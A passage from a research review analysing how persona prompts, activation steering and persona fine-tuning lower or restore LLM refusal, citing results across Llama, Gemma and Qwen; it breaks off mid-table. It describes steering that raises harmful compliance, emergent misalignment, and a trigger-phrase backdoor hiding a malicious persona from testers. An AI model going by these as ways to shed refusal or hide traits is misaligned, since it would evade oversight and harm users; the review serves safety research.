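This result helps reconcile the study with *The Rogue Scalpel*, where harmful features had almost no overlap with refusal. Overlap may indicate which trait vectors affect refusal systematically, while steering in general also carries a small, unpredictable risk of weakening refusal on individual requests. Neither team tested this explanation.

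### Steering a model that already has a persona prompt

The effect of a steering vector can also depend on the character that the prompt describes. Gilg and colleagues applied the same steering to Gemma-3-27B with and without a prompt for an evil persona. Steering raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95% under the evil prompt, compared with 45% compliance when they steered the default assistant.

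This experiment used a "preference vector" rather than a persona vector. Gilg and colleagues had the default assistant choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, then trained a linear probe, a simple predictor, to estimate from the model's activations how strongly the model favoured each task. The probe's weights form the vector. Adding it to the activations on one task's text makes the model more likely to choose that task, whether harmful or harmless.

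Without steering, the evil prompt produced no compliance with harmful requests. In an example from the paper, Gemma refuses to play the cruel character and calls itself a harmless assistant, but takes on the role when steered. On questions about the model itself, where there was nothing harmful to refuse, steering raised a judge's rating of how evil the responses were from 3.14 to 4.9, where the lowest possible rating was 1.

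Gilg and colleagues infer that harmful compliance follows from the change of persona, but the default assistant's results don't fit that explanation well. Its evilness rating stayed at the minimum at every steering strength, yet it complied with 45% of the harmful requests. Steering must therefore weaken refusal even without an evil character, and the persona prompt can account for at most the additional 50 percentage points of compliance.

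The starting value of 0% also makes the interaction hard to measure. The evil prompt might have brought the model close to complying without producing any compliant answers, and steering could then have added just enough to make it comply. That would produce the same figures without any special interaction between prompt and vector. Besides describing cruelty, the prompt states that the character wants to help people do harm. As with the compliant vector, this makes it difficult to separate the persona from an instruction to comply.

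Steering can greatly reduce refusal without making much of the text incoherent. In a related test, Gilg and colleagues steered the default assistant more strongly and raised harmful compliance from 0% to 65%, while a judge found at most 4% of responses incoherent. Zhong and Li's high rate of degenerate output may therefore be due to their vector, its strength or their rough definition of degenerate output. When other steering methods stop a model from refusing, it may more often give a usable harmful answer.

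All these losses of refusal were found in open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. In a pilot on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the preference vector predicted the model's choices well but barely changed them. Steering shifted the probability of choosing a task by 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model may be harder to steer with a single vector because it sends each token through only some of its parts. The pilot used ten pairs of tasks and did not test harmful compliance, so it is only weak evidence of how steering toward a persona would affect refusal in larger models.

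## How far does writing a persona into the weights lower refusal?

Fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B to play particular characters lowered its refusal rate on AdvBench from 98.5% to 74.8%, averaged over 95 characters. Training on villains lowered refusal far more than training on benign characters, some of which barely changed it. Some of the average drop probably has nothing to do with character, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal. Other kinds of persona training have made models refuse more.

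### Role-play fine-tuning

In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), Zhao, Hu and colleagues found that training LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to play a character lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests by 23.7 percentage points. They trained 95 versions of the model, one for each English-language character in the RoleBench dataset, using example responses for that character. The characters range from film villains to the physicist Stephen Hawking. GPT-4o judged whether each response explicitly rejected the harmful request.

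For a closer comparison, the team chose ten characters and trained three models on each. Four were mostly positive, four mostly negative and two hard to classify. The table shows average refusal rates on AdvBench alone and on AdvBench combined with two other sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI.

| Model | Requests | Original | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
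| LLaMA-3-8B | AdvBench | 98.5% | 76.4% | 87.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Three sets | 95.1% | 73.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three sets | 94.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench | 99.4% | 93.1% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Three sets | 98.1% | 91.4% | 85.7% |

Under full fine-tuning, Llama lost the most refusal and Gemma the least, but under LoRA, Gemma lost the most. The table therefore doesn't show that one model family is safer to fine-tune than another. The two methods also used different settings, including a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA.

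Llama lost roughly half as much refusal with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, and its role-play was no weaker, scoring 27.6 compared with 26.6. Refusal can therefore depend on how a developer edits the weights as well as on the character. But the role-play score is a rough guide to a persona's strength, because it measures how much a response's wording overlaps with a reference answer.

Full fine-tuning lowered Llama's average refusal rate across five jailbreak methods from 78.8% to 46.1%, but slightly raised the averages for Qwen and Gemma. Gemma's refusal of cipher requests rose from 25% to 77.5%, while its refusal of requests with an automatically generated suffix fell from 90% to 71.8%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that role-play training made the models worse at decoding requests hidden in ciphers or computer code. If so, some of the apparent gain in safety comes from the models failing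 to understand the requests.

### Was the character also in the prompt?

Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they also described the character in the system prompt when they tested the fine-tuned models. If they did, the drop in refusal would combine the effects of a prompted persona and a weight-edited one. They almost certainly tested the original Llama without a role prompt, because its role-play scores in the 95-character comparison match those they report elsewhere for the model with no prompt. They give no similar evidence for the fine-tuned models.

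In a separate test on the original Llama, a prompt that described a character and told it to ignore moral and legal limits cut refusal on BeaverTails from 91.4% to 63.3%. That prompt included an instruction to comply, and Zhao and colleagues give no refusal rate for the character description alone. The 23.7-point drop may therefore overstate the effect of the weights, but we can't tell by how much from their results.

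### How much of the loss comes from the character?

The strongest evidence that character matters is the gap between villains and benign figures. The version trained to play Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the version for Gaston, the villain of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking version refused 88.9%, and the version for Queen Catherine, a regal character, refused 94.0%. The original models refused between 91% and 100% of plain harmful requests, so Catherine's training can have lowered refusal by only a few percentage points.

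All these versions went through the same kind of fine-tuning, so the procedure alone can't explain the 70-point gap between Krueger and Catherine. The gap more likely comes from the training examples. Those can vary in tone, length and subject as well as in the character's values, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of villainy.

The judge's question may also make villains look more dangerous than they are. In one example, a user asks what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink. The model with Gaston's persona jokes callously but gives the user nothing useful. The original model warns that bleach can kill and advises calling for medical help. Neither response explicitly rejects the question, so the refusal rate doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues did not report how much usable harmful information the role-play models gave.

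Measuring how much the persona itself lowers refusal would also require a control model trained on the same number of ordinary responses without a character. Zhao and colleagues had no such control. The benign characters come closest to one, and their results suggest that role-play training alone can take place with only a fairly small drop in refusal. But the team gives exact refusal rates for only four characters, chosen from the extremes, so readers can't tell how much of the average drop is due to the character and how much to fine-tuning.

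### Harmless training data also weakens refusal

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data contains no harmful examples. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, recount that Qi and colleagues trained models on Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction datasets, and that the models then gave more harmful answers across eleven categories of prohibited use. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe, although training on harmful data reduced safety more. Solving mathematics problems involves no obvious persona, so this is good evidence that a model can lose refusal without gaining a persona.

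Fine-tuning on some harmless data lowers refusal far more than fine-tuning on the benign roles did. Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four models on EmpatheticDialogues, a common training set for emotional-support applications, and tested them on 300 harmful instructions. The share of instructions that succeeded rose from 40.0% to 75.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 59.7% to 88.3% in Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 59.0% in SmolLM3-3B. It fell from 94.3% to 89.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, but that model rarely refused even before fine-tuning.

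An empathetic assistant is a kind of persona, so these results don't show what fine-tuning does without one. They do show that a developer can't judge the risk by whether the character is a villain. In one example from the paper, a model trained on warm responses answered a request about torture while assuring the user of its support. A warm character and a villain could get the same refusal score for different reasons, since the first may comply to please the user and the second because harm suits the role.

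Researchers disagree about why harmless data has this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response and depends on a small part of the weights, which would make it easy to overwrite. It also cites work that points to similarity between the new data and the data that originally taught the model to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists other possible causes, including a few unusual training examples and overly aggressive training settings, but argues instead that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns a model's recognition of harm into a refusal.

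*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) supports part of that argument. It found that harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusal in models that process audio, even though the models could still detect harmful requests. If the same is true of text models, a role-play model may still detect that a request is harmful when it answers in character. None of these studies tested this on a model with a weight-edited persona.

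### A partial repair

Zhao and colleagues also developed a training method that tries to keep the character without losing refusal. It compares how likely each training response is under two prompts:

s_role = log [π_role(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to request x without a system prompt. π_role is the same probability with the character described in the prompt, and π_unsafe is the probability when the prompt adds instructions to ignore safety rules. The method marks a response as risky if s_unsafe is higher than s_role. Both scores divide by the same π_ref, so a response is marked as risky when the unsafe instructions make it more likely than the character description alone does.

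Training then combines the usual role-play objective with a penalty for moving away from the original model on the risky responses. The method marked about 40% of Krueger's examples and 41% of Gaston's as risky, compared with 20% of Hawking's, so even a benign character's training data can contain many responses that this test marks as a threat to safety.

After full fine-tuning with this method, average refusal on the three request sets was 87.1% for Llama, 92.0% for Qwen and 95.2% for Gemma. This recovered 56% to 82% of the refusal lost in ordinary role-play training, with almost no change in role-play scores. With LoRA, all three models came within about 1.5 points of their original refusal rates but lost roughly 15% to 20% of the improvement in role-play, so some of the better refusal recovery may be due to a weaker persona.

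An ablation on Llama suggests that choosing the risky examples explains only part of the recovery in refusal. Applying the same penalty to randomly chosen examples raised refusal from 73.0% to 82.9%, compared with 87.1% for the full method. Staying close to the original model on any examples therefore accounted for about 70% of the gain. The random version also had a slightly lower role-play score than ordinary fine-tuning.

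Llama could also regain its refusals without further training. A method called ROSE generates text while suppressing words that become more likely under an unsafe prompt. It raised the role-play models' average refusal rate from 73.0% to 94.5%, close to the original 95.1%, so role-play training had evidently left much of Llama's ability to refuse in place. With ROSE, however, the models kept less than half of their improvement in role-play.

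### Adding the persona vector during training

A persona vector can also shape what fine-tuning writes into the weights. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait, scaled by a steering coefficient c, to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model toward the trait, the training examples push the weights less toward it.

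In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how this steering affects refusal. They fine-tuned three models on data that expressed either hallucination (confident fabrication) or sycophancy, then repeated the training with the matching vector at coefficients up to 3. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, and how strongly the trait remained after training at the highest coefficient.

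| Model | Training data | ASR, no vector | ASR, c = 3 | Trait expression, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

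Without the vector, the hallucination data left every model far more likely to give harmful answers than the sycophancy data did. Tang and colleagues infer that the hallucination data weakens refusal on its own. This is plausible, but they give no ASR for the original models, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result is also surprising, because a sycophantic model sounds more likely to comply than one that makes things up. One possible reason, which the team did not test, is that training a model to answer confidently when it should decline also makes it less likely to decline harmful requests.

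Adding the hallucination vector during training greatly lowered the ASR but had much less effect on trait expression. Most of the drop in ASR came at coefficients of 1.25 or below, where trait expression was still above 96% in all three models. By this measure, a model could recover much of its refusal while keeping almost all of the persona, so expressing the trait did not make the loss of refusal unavoidable. Predictions of refusal based on the trait score would therefore have been badly wrong.

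Lost capability doesn't explain the change either. Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and for each combination of model and trait, scores on a general knowledge test varied by no more than 2.1 points across the coefficients. The vector may work because it represents hallucination, but no run used a random vector of the same size, so another disturbance during training might have had the same effect.

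The three safety tests sometimes gave different results. On XSTest's unsafe requests, the two Qwen models still complied about 25% to 43% of the time at higher coefficients of the hallucination vector, even though their HarmBench scores were close to zero. For sycophancy, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's HarmBench ASR ended unchanged and its StrongREJECT score fell, but its unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Every data point comes from a single training run. The falls of 39 to 85 points for hallucination are probably too large and consistent to be chance, but Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% for sycophancy could easily be noise.

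### Can a model become malicious and still refuse?

Emergent misalignment offers another way to study whether persona and refusal are linked. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can begin to misbehave on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the training changes the model's character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found an internal "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model it examined, and steering along that feature could increase or reduce the misbehaviour.

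If losing refusal were part of having a malicious persona, an emergently misaligned model should accept harmful requests as readily as a jailbroken model, whose training or prompt makes it comply. A fair test would give both models the same requests and count refusals. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared harmful behaviour with how a model describes itself, but did not include a jailbroken model.

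Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B models on six narrow kinds of bad data and asked each model 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten responses to between 87% and 93% of the questions. When asked to choose between descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI, these models chose the misaligned one as describing themselves in at least 96% of trials.

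Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice also gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively, yet they identified with the aligned AI every time. The insecure-code model recognised only 14% of its high-harm responses as its own, compared with 97% of its low-harm ones. A model can therefore give harmful answers without describing itself as malicious, though self-description is only one sign of a persona.

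These figures measure harmful responses, not refusals. Many of the questions call for a decent answer rather than a refusal, so a prejudiced response counts as harmful even if the model would still refuse to help with a crime. Taking the worst of ten responses also makes the percentages higher than a user would see in a single conversation.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested deliberately misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a refusal benchmark, but gives contradictory interpretations of the results. The models' average score was 0.003. On the benchmark's usual scale, that means they gave almost no useful help with harmful requests, despite being misaligned. A caption in the paper gives this interpretation, but the main text treats higher scores as safer and concludes that the training destroyed the models' safety. Without the underlying responses, we can't tell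 which interpretation is correct.

Researchers also disagree about whether these models have acquired a coherent new character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that fine-tuning instead damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Harmful answers could then come from a poorly maintained assistant persona rather than a coherent villainous one.

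A model can also learn a malicious character directly. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on "evil" responses to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. These models became much more misaligned than models trained on incorrect advice, while their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The incorrect-advice models showed almost no misalignment, which seems to conflict with Weckauff's results for harmful medical models. But Su and colleagues counted responses as misaligned only if they showed clear intent to harm or supported illegal or unethical acts, not if the advice was merely wrong.

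Their work also shows that a single test can miss a weight-edited persona. In one experiment, they trained models on 500 malicious examples that began with a trigger phrase and 500 benign examples without it. The unwanted trait then appeared strongly when the phrase was present and otherwise stayed near its original level. A tester who didn't know the phrase could therefore see only normal behaviour.

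### Persona training that strengthens refusal

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* tries to use a weight-edited persona as a defence. Its safe character is honest, kind and empathetic. The training data is mostly that character's answers to personality and values questionnaires, partly rewritten as everyday situations, plus refusals of 240 harmful requests.

The comparison models were trained on nearly the same amount of text, with the same 240 harmful requests and ordinary refusals, but with general conversations in place of the character's answers. This is a better control than most persona studies have, although the safe-role refusals also appealed to the character's values, so the models differed in both the character's answers and the wording of the refusals. The table gives average ASRs, where lower is safer. The prefilling columns show a harder test, in which the tester starts the model's response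 with an agreeable phrase.

| Model | Original | Ordinary training | Safe-role training | Ordinary, with prefilling | Safe role, with prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 73.6% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| LRC-4B | 37.2% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
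| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

The first four are base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants. Most of their improvement came from training on refusals of any kind, and the safe role usually added a smaller gain. The safe role's advantage was much larger with prefilling, which suggests that the model depended less on opening with a refusal.

On the two models that already had assistant training, ordinary refusals worked better on average than the safe role in the standard tests, while the prefilling tests gave opposite results for the two models. On this evidence, a developer who wants to protect an existing chat model has little reason to prefer the safe role.

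Cheung and Yang obtained a safer model by training on data with low agreeableness, which in the Big Five means being blunt and resistant to social pressure. In their main method, the disagreeable character is the user, and the assistant responds warmly and tries to calm the conversation. The model therefore learns to deal with difficult people rather than to be difficult itself.

In Cheung and Yang's first experiment, training on existing conversations with disagreeable users lowered the success rate of harmful instructions in all four models. The rate fell from 94.3% to 51.3% in Llama and from 59.7% to 43.3% in Mistral, but by 4 points in Qwen and 2 in SmolLM3. They had used Llama and the same benchmark to choose low agreeableness from ten candidate traits, so Llama's large drop is weaker evidence than the results on the other three models.

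In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote different parts of the same set of conversations. Making only the users less agreeable recovered much of the safety that generic warmth training had lost, but the models did not become warmer. Rewriting the assistant's responses as well restored the warmth and kept the gain in safety. However, the paper's example of a "warm refusal" is not very firm. In response to the request about torture, the model apologises, says it isn't sure what the user means and offers to help if they explain.

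*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, by Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), describes a method that uses just 66 short personality statements and no harmful requests. Each statement expresses an undesirable trait, such as insulting people, and the model learns to respond that it does not agree. The method makes this difficult by disturbing the model's activations:

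min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x) + δ, y) ]

For a statement x, f(x) is the model's internal activation and y is the disagreeing response. The inner step searches for the disturbance δ, up to size ε, that most strongly pushes the model to agree. The outer step adjusts the trainable weights θ so that the model still disagrees under that disturbance.

After 30 rounds of this training, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate was near zero on HarmBench's direct requests and very low against five jailbreak methods, and its general ability changed little. It also refused 66% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 53%, so part of the gain could come from greater reluctance to answer. A model that had undergone similar training on explicit harmful requests refused 99% of these harmless requests.

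The personality content may matter less than the method's name suggests. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on inverted traits, randomly shuffled responses and traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests. All of these eventually brought the ASR down to 5% or less, but they damaged general ability much more. The models therefore did not need an agreeable or conscientious character to stop complying, though the right statements helped them stay useful. In the main version, the model is trained to answer all 66 statements with the same sentence of disagreement, so it may be learning to reject things in general. Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the internal direction for disagreement with the refusal direction, which would help test this.

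## When the same persona is prompted and steered, which lowers refusal more?

Neither method lowers refusal more in every model. In the most direct comparison, steering produced far more unsafe answers than prompting in Llama-3.1-8B, but prompting produced more in Gemma-3-27B and two Qwen3.5 models. The researchers checked only in Llama that steering expressed the personas about as strongly as prompting did, so steering may have produced few unsafe answers in the other three models because it was too weak.

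### The same personas under three methods

Li and colleagues made this comparison using their 25 Big Five personas, which they gave to four ordinary chat models and two reasoning models. Ten personas have one trait set high or low and the rest moderate, ten combine several traits, and four approximate the Dark Triad. The last, a neutral assistant with every trait moderate, is the baseline.

The team tested each persona as a system prompt, first alone and then with five harmless sample exchanges. For steering, they extracted a vector for each Big Five trait from 200 pairs of sentences, one high in the trait and one low, matched for length and topic. Each vector had length one, and the steering coefficient was 1 in all four ordinary models. None of these three methods changes the model's weights.

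The models responded to about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, including medical advice, cybersecurity and violence. Llama Guard 3 labelled each response safe or unsafe, so the results are attack success rates (ASRs) rather than refusal rates. The table gives averages over 24 personas, excluding the neutral one because it has no trait to steer toward.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Persona prompt with examples | Steering |
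|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Persona prompts raised the ASR by 14 to 25 points over the neutral prompt in all four models. Cao's one-sentence traits shifted refusal by only 5 to 13 points. The difference may be because many of the personas here are more extreme, but the requests and judges also differed. Steering raised the ASR by 58.5 points in Llama and 6.6 points in the smaller Qwen model, and barely changed it in the other two.

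The answer also depends on whether the prompt includes examples. In Gemma, steering lowered refusal less than a persona prompt alone but more than a persona prompt with examples. Adding examples removed most of the prompt's effect in Llama and all of it in Gemma, but little of it in the Qwen models.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the examples alone by running Llama with neutral examples and no persona description. The ASR was 2.8%, slightly below the 3.3% baseline, and they conclude that harmless examples make a model a little safer. However, they ran this control once for each of the 25 personas, and the run labelled "low conscientiousness" scored 9.1% while the neutral one scored 0.5%. If every run had used the same kind of neutral text, the scores should have been about the same. Li and colleagues suggest that the neutral examples carried traces of personality, but some persona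 text may have been left in the control by mistake. If so, 0.5% is a better estimate than 2.8%, and the examples protect the model more than Li and colleagues conclude.

### The reversal on Llama

The most striking result is for a persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness, which the prompt describes as organised, thorough, sympathetic and kind. Llama's ASR was 3.7% when Li and colleagues prompted this persona and 81.8% when they steered toward it, the highest of all 24. With steering, ASR rose from 4% to 100% on requests about violence and was at least 54% in every area. When one user asked how to plagiarise without being caught, the prompted model declined in a sentence, while the steered one called plagiarism a vital part of academic work and began listing strategies.

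Li and colleagues call this the "prosocial persona paradox", and it also occurs with single traits. Steering toward high openness gave 81.0%, high conscientiousness 77.2% and high agreeableness 72.3%, while prompting the same three personas gave 10.5%, 5.4% and 2.7%. Low conscientiousness showed the opposite pattern, with 41.4% when prompted and 29.5% when steered.

Combined personas do get a larger push, because the method adds one vector per trait without rescaling the total. The length of the sum of two vectors of length one is

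‖v₁ + v₂‖ = √(2 + 2 cos θ)

where θ is the angle between them. The conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.44 in Llama, so their sum is about 1.7 times as long as either one. For the five-trait Dark Triad persona, the same calculation gives about 2.3. Steering toward combined personas gave an average ASR of 68.3%, compared with 52.8% for single traits. Some of that gap may come from the characters themselves, since the combined personas were also somewhat more dangerous as prompts. The single-trait average is still far above the 14.6% that the same ten personas scored as prompts, so the larger push can't explain the reversal.

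A persona's prompt can add associations that its steering vector lacks, even when both specify the same traits. Narcissism and Machiavellianism have identical trait settings in this scheme, so they receive identical vectors, and their steered ASRs were equal in every model. Their prompts use different names, and their prompted ASRs differed by 4 to 12 points.

Some personas clearly change places in Llama, but a persona that is safe when prompted isn't reliably dangerous when steered. Across all 24 personas in Llama, the rank correlation between prompted and steered ASR was −0.371, where −1 would mean a complete reversal and 0 no relationship. The p-value of 0.074 is weak evidence of any relationship. When recalculated from the published rates without low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, the correlation is only about −0.21.

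Averages can hide reversals in other models too. In Qwen3.5-9B, prompting lowered refusal more overall, but the conscientious and agreeable persona went from 7.5% when prompted to 23.5% when steered. A "competitive achiever" persona, high in conscientiousness and extraversion and low in agreeableness, went from 10.0% to 44.5%. Steering toward any one of its three traits gave 5% or less, so a tester who checked only single traits would have missed the combined effect.

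### Could the judge have exaggerated the difference?

Llama Guard sometimes labels text unsafe when it contains little that could be used to cause harm, as happened in Zhong and Li's experiments on the same Llama model. Li and colleagues found a similar problem. In one example, the steered Dark Triad persona gave an incoherent response to a request for attack code, and Llama Guard labelled it unsafe although it contained no code. They classified 38% of the "unsafe" responses about violence as refusals.

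The checks on the judge, Llama Guard, are weaker than they look. Three people labelled 100 responses and mostly agreed with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show that they agreed with Llama Guard. In another check, Llama Guard matched the majority of three automated judges on 90.5% of 1,500 responses, but it was one of the three, which makes agreement more likely.

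The judge is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Li and colleagues describe the unsafe samples they read from the steered conscientious and agreeable persona as coherent and on topic, as in the plagiarism example. They don't report what share of all steered responses were incoherent, so the 61.8% average for Llama is the share that Llama Guard flagged, not necessarily the share that would have helped someone do harm.

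### Was the steering simply stronger?

A persona can look more dangerous under steering than under prompting because steering produces a stronger version of it. To test this on Llama, Li and colleagues compared persona strength on harmless prompts, then measured safety at the steering coefficient where the two methods were closest in strength.

They chose three personas: low conscientiousness, high conscientiousness with high agreeableness, and the Dark Triad composite. The prompted and steered models each responded to 50 everyday prompts, and another language model rated every response on each Big Five trait from −2 to 2, with 0 for a neutral assistant. The strength of a persona is

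S = (1/|T|) Σ dₜrₜ

where T is the set of traits that the persona makes high or low, rₜ is the average rating for trait t, and dₜ is 1 for a high trait and −1 for a low one. If the conscientious and agreeable persona averages 1.5 on one trait and 0.5 on the other, its strength is 1. The team tried five coefficients from 0.25 to 1.5 and chose the one with the smallest average gap in S between steering and prompting.

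The best-matching steering strength was 1, which the researchers had already used in the main experiment. At that strength, the three personas had an average attack success rate of 25.5% when prompted and 59.2% when steered. The Dark Triad persona rose from 31.3% to 66.3%, but the low-conscientiousness persona still had a higher rate when prompted. The neutral assistant scored 3.8% in the steering setup, close to its usual 3.3%, so the steering software did not cause the increase.

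The match was worst for the conscientious and agreeable persona, which matters most. Its gap was 0.41, compared with 0.12 for low conscientiousness, 0.13 for the Dark Triad and an average of 0.22. A lower coefficient of 0.75 would have narrowed this gap slightly, to 0.33. Li and colleagues give only the size of the gap, so we can't tell whether steering expressed this persona more or less strongly than the prompt did.

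When they varied the coefficient for five personas, the average ASR rose from 11.3% at 0.25 to 33.8% at 0.5 and 70.2% at 2. The same five averaged 21.1% when prompted, so even in Llama, steering was more dangerous than prompting on average only at the higher coefficients. The conscientious and agreeable persona had an ASR at least as high as the low-conscientiousness one at every coefficient, so one badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain their reversal.

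This test is much weaker as evidence that steering reverses the whole ranking. At the two lowest coefficients, the rank correlation between prompted and steered ASR was −0.9 (p = 0.037), but the choice of personas almost guaranteed a strong negative correlation. The five personas included the two most dangerous and the two least dangerous of the 24 under steering in the main experiment. As prompts, the two most dangerous were fairly safe, and the two least dangerous were among the worst. The correlation of −0.371 across all 24 is a fairer estimate.

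### Was the steering too weak in Gemma and Qwen?

Li and colleagues conclude that Gemma and the larger Qwen model are robust to steering toward a persona, but their results are equally consistent with the steering vectors having almost no effect on the models at all. Steered Gemma had an average ASR of 10.8%, compared with 10.7% under the neutral prompt, and all 24 personas fell between 9.5% and 11.7%.

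Models differ in the size of their internal activations, so a vector of length one can have a large effect on one model and a barely noticeable effect on another. The team did not check whether steered Gemma or Qwen expressed the personas on harmless prompts, so a low ASR could mean either that the model took on the persona and kept refusing or that it never took on the persona.

They also steered the models at different depths. In Llama, they steered eight consecutive layers in the first half of the network. In the other models, they steered eight layers spread over a range that extended about two-thirds of the way through. The models therefore differ in the location of the steering as well as its effective strength.

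Qwen3.5-9B is a partial exception. A few combined personas had large effects on it, so its steering vectors were strong enough to have some effect. But its average of 9.4% depends on a single coefficient, and Llama's average changed sixfold as the coefficient rose. The prompting results for Gemma and Qwen are good evidence that persona prompts can make those models less safe, but the steering results don't show which method would reduce safety more at matched strength.

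### Do the two methods act differently inside the model?

Li and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare Llama's activations under each method. The average similarity between a persona prompt and the same prompt with examples was 0.83 to 0.92. The similarity between prompting and steering fell as low as 0.13 to 0.20 in the later layers. They take this as evidence that prompting and steering produce unsafe behaviour in different ways.

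The low values are each persona's minimum over the layers. Averaged over all the layers examined, the similarity was 0.51 to 0.54, so the minimums alone overstate the difference between the methods. The comparison used 20 requests and covered only low conscientiousness, high agreeableness and high neuroticism. It did not include the conscientious and agreeable persona.

Steering also moved the activations three to five times as far from their usual values as prompting did. But this was apparently measured at a coefficient of 4, which Li and colleagues say they used in some of their internal analyses, rather than the coefficient of 1 used in the main experiment. If the movement is roughly proportional to the coefficient, steering in the main experiment would have moved the activations about as far as a prompt. If the measurement was instead made at a coefficient of 1, steering would be a much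 larger disturbance than prompting even when the persona comes across equally strongly.

These results apply to one way of steering. A steering method trained to reproduce the effects of a prompt, as in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), might behave more like prompting. Li and colleagues also never combined prompting with steering, although the two can interact. Gilg and colleagues found that adding a steering vector made an evil persona prompt far more dangerous, while subtracting it moved the evil character back toward the ordinary assistant's voice.

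Li and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each trait vector and Llama's refusal direction. Conscientiousness pointed furthest away from refusal, at −0.164 on average, followed by agreeableness at −0.105 and openness at −0.090. Extraversion was close to zero, at −0.025, and neuroticism pointed slightly toward refusal, at 0.079. This could explain the reversal. A prompt describes a conscientious character who follows rules, but adding the conscientiousness vector moves the model away from refusing.

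The explanation works fairly well for the high traits. Steering toward high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness gave the highest ASRs, followed by high extraversion, while high neuroticism gave only 8.7%. But the explanation doesn't account for why steering toward low traits also weakened refusal. Subtracting the conscientiousness vector should push Llama toward refusal, but the ASR rose from the 3.3% baseline to 29.5%.

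### Splitting the effect of a trait in two

A simple calculation separates the effect of a trait's direction from the effect that steering has in both directions. Li and colleagues did not do this calculation, but they published the rates it needs. If H is the ASR for steering toward a high trait and L is the ASR for the low one, then

shared part = (H + L) / 2

directional part = (H − L) / 2

For conscientiousness, H is 77.2% and L is 29.5%, so the shared part is 53.4% and the directional part is 23.9 points. Adding the directional part to the shared part gives the high-trait result, and subtracting it gives the low-trait result. For neuroticism, H is 8.7% and L is 62.5%, so the shared part is 35.6% and the directional part is −26.9 points. The directional part is negative because low neuroticism was more dangerous than high neuroticism.

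The table repeats this for every trait in Llama. It also gives the directional part for the same personas as prompts.

| Trait | High, steered | Low, steered | Shared part, steered | Directional part, steered | Directional part, prompted |
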